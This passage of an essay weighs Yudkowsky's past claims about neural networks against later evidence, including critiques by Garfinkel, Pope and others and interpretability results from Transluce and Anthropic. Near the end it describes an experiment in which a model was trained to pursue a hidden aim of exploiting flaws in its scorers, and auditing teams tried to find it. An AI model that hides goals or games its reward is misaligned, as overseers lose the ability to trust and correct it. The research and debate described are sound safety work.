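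"Wrong only about timing" is a little too generous to Yudkowsky. It fits the safety argument of 2006 and his 2008 statement that the failures so far proved nothing. But from 1998 to 2002 he argued that people would have to program the parts of a mind by hand, which is a mistake about method. Timing also matters a great deal to an institute choosing what to work on, and MIRI spent most of a decade on mathematics for a kind of machine that nobody has yet built.

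### Yudkowsky's own admission

In March 2023, on episode 368 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yudkowsky admitted he had been wrong about scale. He recalled having said that stacking more layers of transformers, the network design behind today's language models, would not get all the way to AGI. "GPT-4 is past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us," he said, and added that when this happens you want to notice and say "oops". Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, and he said yes. He also credited Gwern with having been closer to the truth.

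In another interview he made a weaker claim, that GPT-4 was "a bit beyond in some ways" what he had expected. He also said it had been very hard to predict which abilities would come with each increase in size.

This admission concerns how far one kind of network would go. He wasn't asked about the essays of 2007 and 2008, and he did not say that his older theory of intelligence had misled him. In a TED talk the same year he described modern AI systems as "giant, inscrutable matrices" that engineers nudge towards better performance until they inexplicably start working. He guessed that something smarter than humanity was zero to two breakthroughs away, each the size of the transformer. He had given up most of his doubts that networks could reach that level, but he still had all of his objections to the way engineers were getting them there.

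### Should a wrong theory lower trust in the conclusion?

Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) made the most careful case that it should. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. He was not trying to settle how dangerous AI is, but he put the chance of an AI catastrophe that ends or ruins humanity's future this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

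Most of his examples are older than the quarrel over neural networks:

- In 1999 Yudkowsky, then about twenty, expected revolutionary nanotechnology by 2010, and human extinction after it by default.
- In 2001 the Singularity Institute expected its small team to build a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- The institute announced a new programming language, Flare, in which it expected to solve problems that people could not realistically solve in any other.
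- In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement that has a few deep insights and writes an AI able to reprogram itself.

Garfinkel thought the last picture came from the AI of its day, when progress meant writing better code. It left out training and assumed that the team would need little computing power. Yudkowsky had argued that the design of a mind can't be very long, because a human genome takes up less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel granted that ten million lines of code might be enough to train a system with all of a person's abilities, but pointed out that a lack of computing power could still limit progress. This describes the following years rather well. The program that trains a large language model is fairly short, but running it is very expensive.

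Garfinkel warned readers that he had cherry-picked the examples, that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better, and that there was about a 50% chance he would want to correct something. (Hanson had defended the hand-typed knowledge base Cyc in the same debate, so Yudkowsky's opponent did not come out of it clean.)

The first reply came from Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, who thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. Anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, he wrote, and people without one have mostly avoided making big claims. Listeners should ask which ideas to take seriously, and many of them had moved towards Yudkowsky's over the previous ten years. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, and proposed adjusting for it. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and Ngo thinks them 10% likely. Halve the 90% to 45%, give it 30%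 of the weight, and give Ngo's own view the rest:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 ≈ 0.2

That makes a project that depends on those claims about twice as valuable as it would be on Ngo's view alone, which is a small difference for such decisions.

Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, thought this badly understated the stakes. He supposed that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. If so, work to prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone would matter in only one world in 10,000, because AI would destroy the others. Shah's own estimate was below 50%, which would reduce the value of that work by less than half. Ngo answered that nobody should adopt one number from a worldview without the rest of it. I think Shah is right that the number matters to someone with money to allocate, and Ngo is right that a bad record on dates and methods is weak evidence of whether an idea deserves attention.

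Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) replies to an interview in which Yudkowsky said that optimists were waiting for reality to turn them into "grizzled old cynics" who understand why their problem is hard. Pope, who put the chance of doom at around 5%, pointed out that the grizzled old cynics had been wrong about deep learning. Standard statistical theory implied that a network with far more weights than training examples would memorise the examples and fail on anything new. The theorists could explain in detail why deep learning was impossible, and changed their minds only after it worked. Pope put the Yudkowsky of 2008 in the same group.

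One reader called this a misrepresentation, because the 2008 essay attacks an inference from resemblance and never says that nobody can build an AI out of neural networks. That is a fair reading of the essay, but Pope also had a newer example. While arguing with Paul Christiano about how hard alignment would be, Yudkowsky assumed that GANs (pairs of networks in which one makes images and the other tries to tell them from real ones) had not worked at the first attempt. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says they worked within a day. Pope argued that if someone's sense of what is difficult in machine learning is unreliable, so is their sense of what is difficult in making it safe, where there are far fewer examples to learn from.

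Pope also responded to a remark of Yudkowsky's about error. Yudkowsky had said that he was certainly wrong about something, but that someone building their first rocket would be surprised if the mistake made it fly twice as high on half the fuel. Pope wasn't sure whether Yudkowsky meant his own mistakes or the optimists'. If he meant his own, Pope thought the comparison was backwards, because Yudkowsky is the critic listing reasons the rocket will fail, not the person building it. If he gives three independent reasons, and each has a 50% chance of destroying the rocket, it survives one time in eight. If one of those reasons is wrong, it survives one time in four.

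The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to mistakes that made him more pessimistic. His mistake about neural networks mostly made him more hopeful. He thought there would be time to work out a safer kind of machine before the opaque kind succeeded, and there wasn't. By his own standards, finding out that he was wrong should make the outlook worse. The mistakes in Garfinkel's list made him more pessimistic. If AI needs huge amounts of computing power, then a team in a basement can't take the world by surprise, and other people have more chances to notice trouble.

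Turner saw the same habit of thought in both periods. In a later written exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky said that no amount of gradient descent on a huge network would produce something like an evolved human, with a few megabytes of inherited brain wiring and a childhood. Turner compared this with the 2008 argument that a network need not be intelligent because it resembles a brain in one respect. He agreed that similar things don't always share a given property, but objected that very different things can still share one, as birds and aeroplanes both fly. He thought that whether a trained network can acquire something like human morals depends on what kinds of solution training favours, which people can study directly.

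Turner and Pope both work on the same theory, that values in people and machines come mostly from training on experience, so their views aren't independent evidence. But the logical point doesn't depend on the theory.

### Grown and not designed

Yudkowsky had once argued that engineers should choose a foundation other than neural networks. By 2025 AI companies had chosen neural networks, and he and Nate Soares made that choice a main reason for alarm in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe modern AIs as grown, because engineers write the training program and choose the data, but gradient descent sets the billions of weights. They argue that nobody can therefore decide what the system will want. Engineers can only train it to behave well where they are watching and hope it behaves well elsewhere.

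The book's online companion also answers people who concluded from the success of this method that there is nothing about intelligence to understand. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* argues that the different things brains do must share a common pattern, because evolution selected human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes, and the same brains went on to design nuclear reactors without first growing a special region for it. In 2002, Yudkowsky had cited the cortex's 52 areas against people who hoped for one simple principle. The two arguments can be reconciled, since many specialised parts might serve one general ability, but the emphasis has moved towards the view his opponents used to hold.

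Yudkowsky and Soares also cite what researchers already know. Solomonoff's theory, which Legg used, gives an exact meaning to the idea that a simpler explanation is better, and engineers understand Deep Blue completely. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a language model might never have a short explanation, because the mechanism behind a single behavior may be spread over a thousand places in the network, but they think this would be a fact about language models and not about intelligence.

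They say their case for danger doesn't depend on any of this. It does matter for what people should do after stopping the race to build superintelligence, since there is no point in waiting for a science that can't exist. In 2006 understanding was supposed to let a careful project build superintelligence first, but by 2025 the lack of understanding had become a reason to stop everyone.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) objected that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on theory and parables, when a book with such a title ought to be full of evidence. The three run a company that wants to automate work, so they have an interest in how the argument is settled. Their complaint about the confidence of the title is reasonable. But one of the book's claims, that people can't see what goes on inside these systems, can be tested.

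### What people can read inside a network

In 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that the user of a neural network has no idea how it makes its decisions, and that networks "cannot easily be rendered unopaque". In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had solved this problem. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside networks), replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. One of the firm's partners eventually conceded that the claim was false.

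But researchers can now interpret some of what happens inside a model. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an example that impressed them. In late 2024, people were sharing a question that language models got wrong: whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger. The laboratory Transluce had recorded what kinds of text most strongly activated each position in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When the model answered that 9.11 was bigger, some of the strongest activations were linked in the summaries to the September 11 attacks, dates, and Bible verses. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

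Yudkowsky says he applauded because he had never before seen anyone find a mistaken thought in a language model and remove it. He adds that finding the same mistake in a five-line program would have been trivial.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic went further with a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the model from units that each tend to respond to one recognisable idea, and traced which units led to a given answer. To check the results, they changed the corresponding activity in the real model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated units for Texas and then used them to get to Austin. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" activity with "California" activity, it answered Sacramento. In another test, the model added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one path and working out its exact last digit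 along another. Asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which did not match the process the researchers had traced.

The method has severe limits. It gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of what the model was doing. Working out how the model handled a single short prompt took hours. Later in 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published a long study of how the same model decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width, one small skill out of an unknown number. The model represents the number of characters already in the line as a position along a curve in its activations, and compares it with the width of the line.

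Yudkowsky most wanted to be able to read a model's goal. A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues comes closest to testing whether this is possible. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting flaws in the systems that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, and it was able to talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data. The result is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, the researchers had planted it deliberately, and searching the training data helped a great deal. If a model developed a goal that nobody intended, its training data might not contain such evidence.

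The first half of the 2006 claim is out of date, because people sometimes have a fairly good idea how a network made a particular decision. The second half holds, since this understanding was hard to get and covers very little of any large model. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it would need to be, a hundredfold range that shows how little evidence there is. They say that about ten years earlier they told a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on the subject if it could, and that they would still give that advice.

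Their standard of understanding is Deep Blue, whose engineers could say what every number in the program meant. Biologists can't do that for a cell, but they still cure diseases, so a lower standard may be useful. It would have to be high enough for people to detect when a system is hiding something.

### Whether networks learned what people mean

Yudkowsky had argued since 2003 that a machine trained on examples of human happiness would learn something else that fits the examples, such as smile-shaped objects. In 2022 Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, questioned this by pointing to image generation. Networks trained on photographs of faces produce convincing new ones, though nobody ever wrote down what a face is. She suggested that if networks can learn something as complicated as a face this accurately, they might learn human values too.

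Jacob Cannell defended this criticism when a reader asked which prediction had failed. The reader noted that in "Magical Categories" Yudkowsky had allowed for a machine that makes very realistic tiny sculptures of human faces. Cannell answered that the sculptor in that passage is a superintelligence. Yudkowsky expected the failure to come earlier, when an ordinary learning system acquires the concept that will become the superintelligence's goal, and networks now do that step well. The reader was right that the essay makes no explicit forecast to mark as false, but most people who read it did, as Cannell said, come away expecting cruder concepts than networks have learned.

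Barnett, one of the three critics of the book, gave the argument its best-known form in a 2023 LessWrong post. Yudkowsky had once imagined a man who asks a powerful machine to get his mother out of a burning building and as far from it as possible. The machine blows up the building, which moves her a long way. The lesson was that a wish leaves out nearly everything the person cares about, and that trying to write it all down would be hopeless. Barnett said that GPT-4 can judge such cases about as well as an ordinary person. If so, people can now run a program that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones with roughly human accuracy, which was supposed to be extremely hard to get. He did not say that this solves alignment, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values.

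Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that he had misread them. They said they had always assumed a clever machine would know what people want. The difficulty, in their view, was making it *want* the same things, and a model's correct answers to questions about ethics show only that it can predict those answers. Yudkowsky's 2006 emails to Hibbard support this reply, because they already made that distinction.

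A narrower version of Barnett's point survives the reply. Before anyone can train a machine to want the right things, they need a way to score what it does, and in 2008 nobody knew how to write a program that could score "did this make people's lives better?" Companies now use language models to do such scoring, and it works well enough to produce chatbots that are mostly helpful and polite. Nobody knows how accurate the scores would be for a much more capable system that is looking for ways to get a high one. A language model that correctly scores every case a person would think of may be wrong about a strange case that the system finds.

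Pope doubts that a machine trained with rewards will seek reward, as he thinks Yudkowsky's smiley argument assumes. He thinks a reward instead strengthens whatever pattern of thought came just before it. He applies the same idea to MIRI's favourite analogy, in which evolution selected people to have descendants and got people who like ice cream. In his account, evolution built circuits that reward sugar and fat rather than adjusting anybody's tastes directly, and people who eat ice cream learn to like it because those circuits respond. His remedy is to avoid rewarding an AI for doing bad things. He admits that this is not easy, because the reward often comes from another trained network, and its makers don't know exactly what it rewards.
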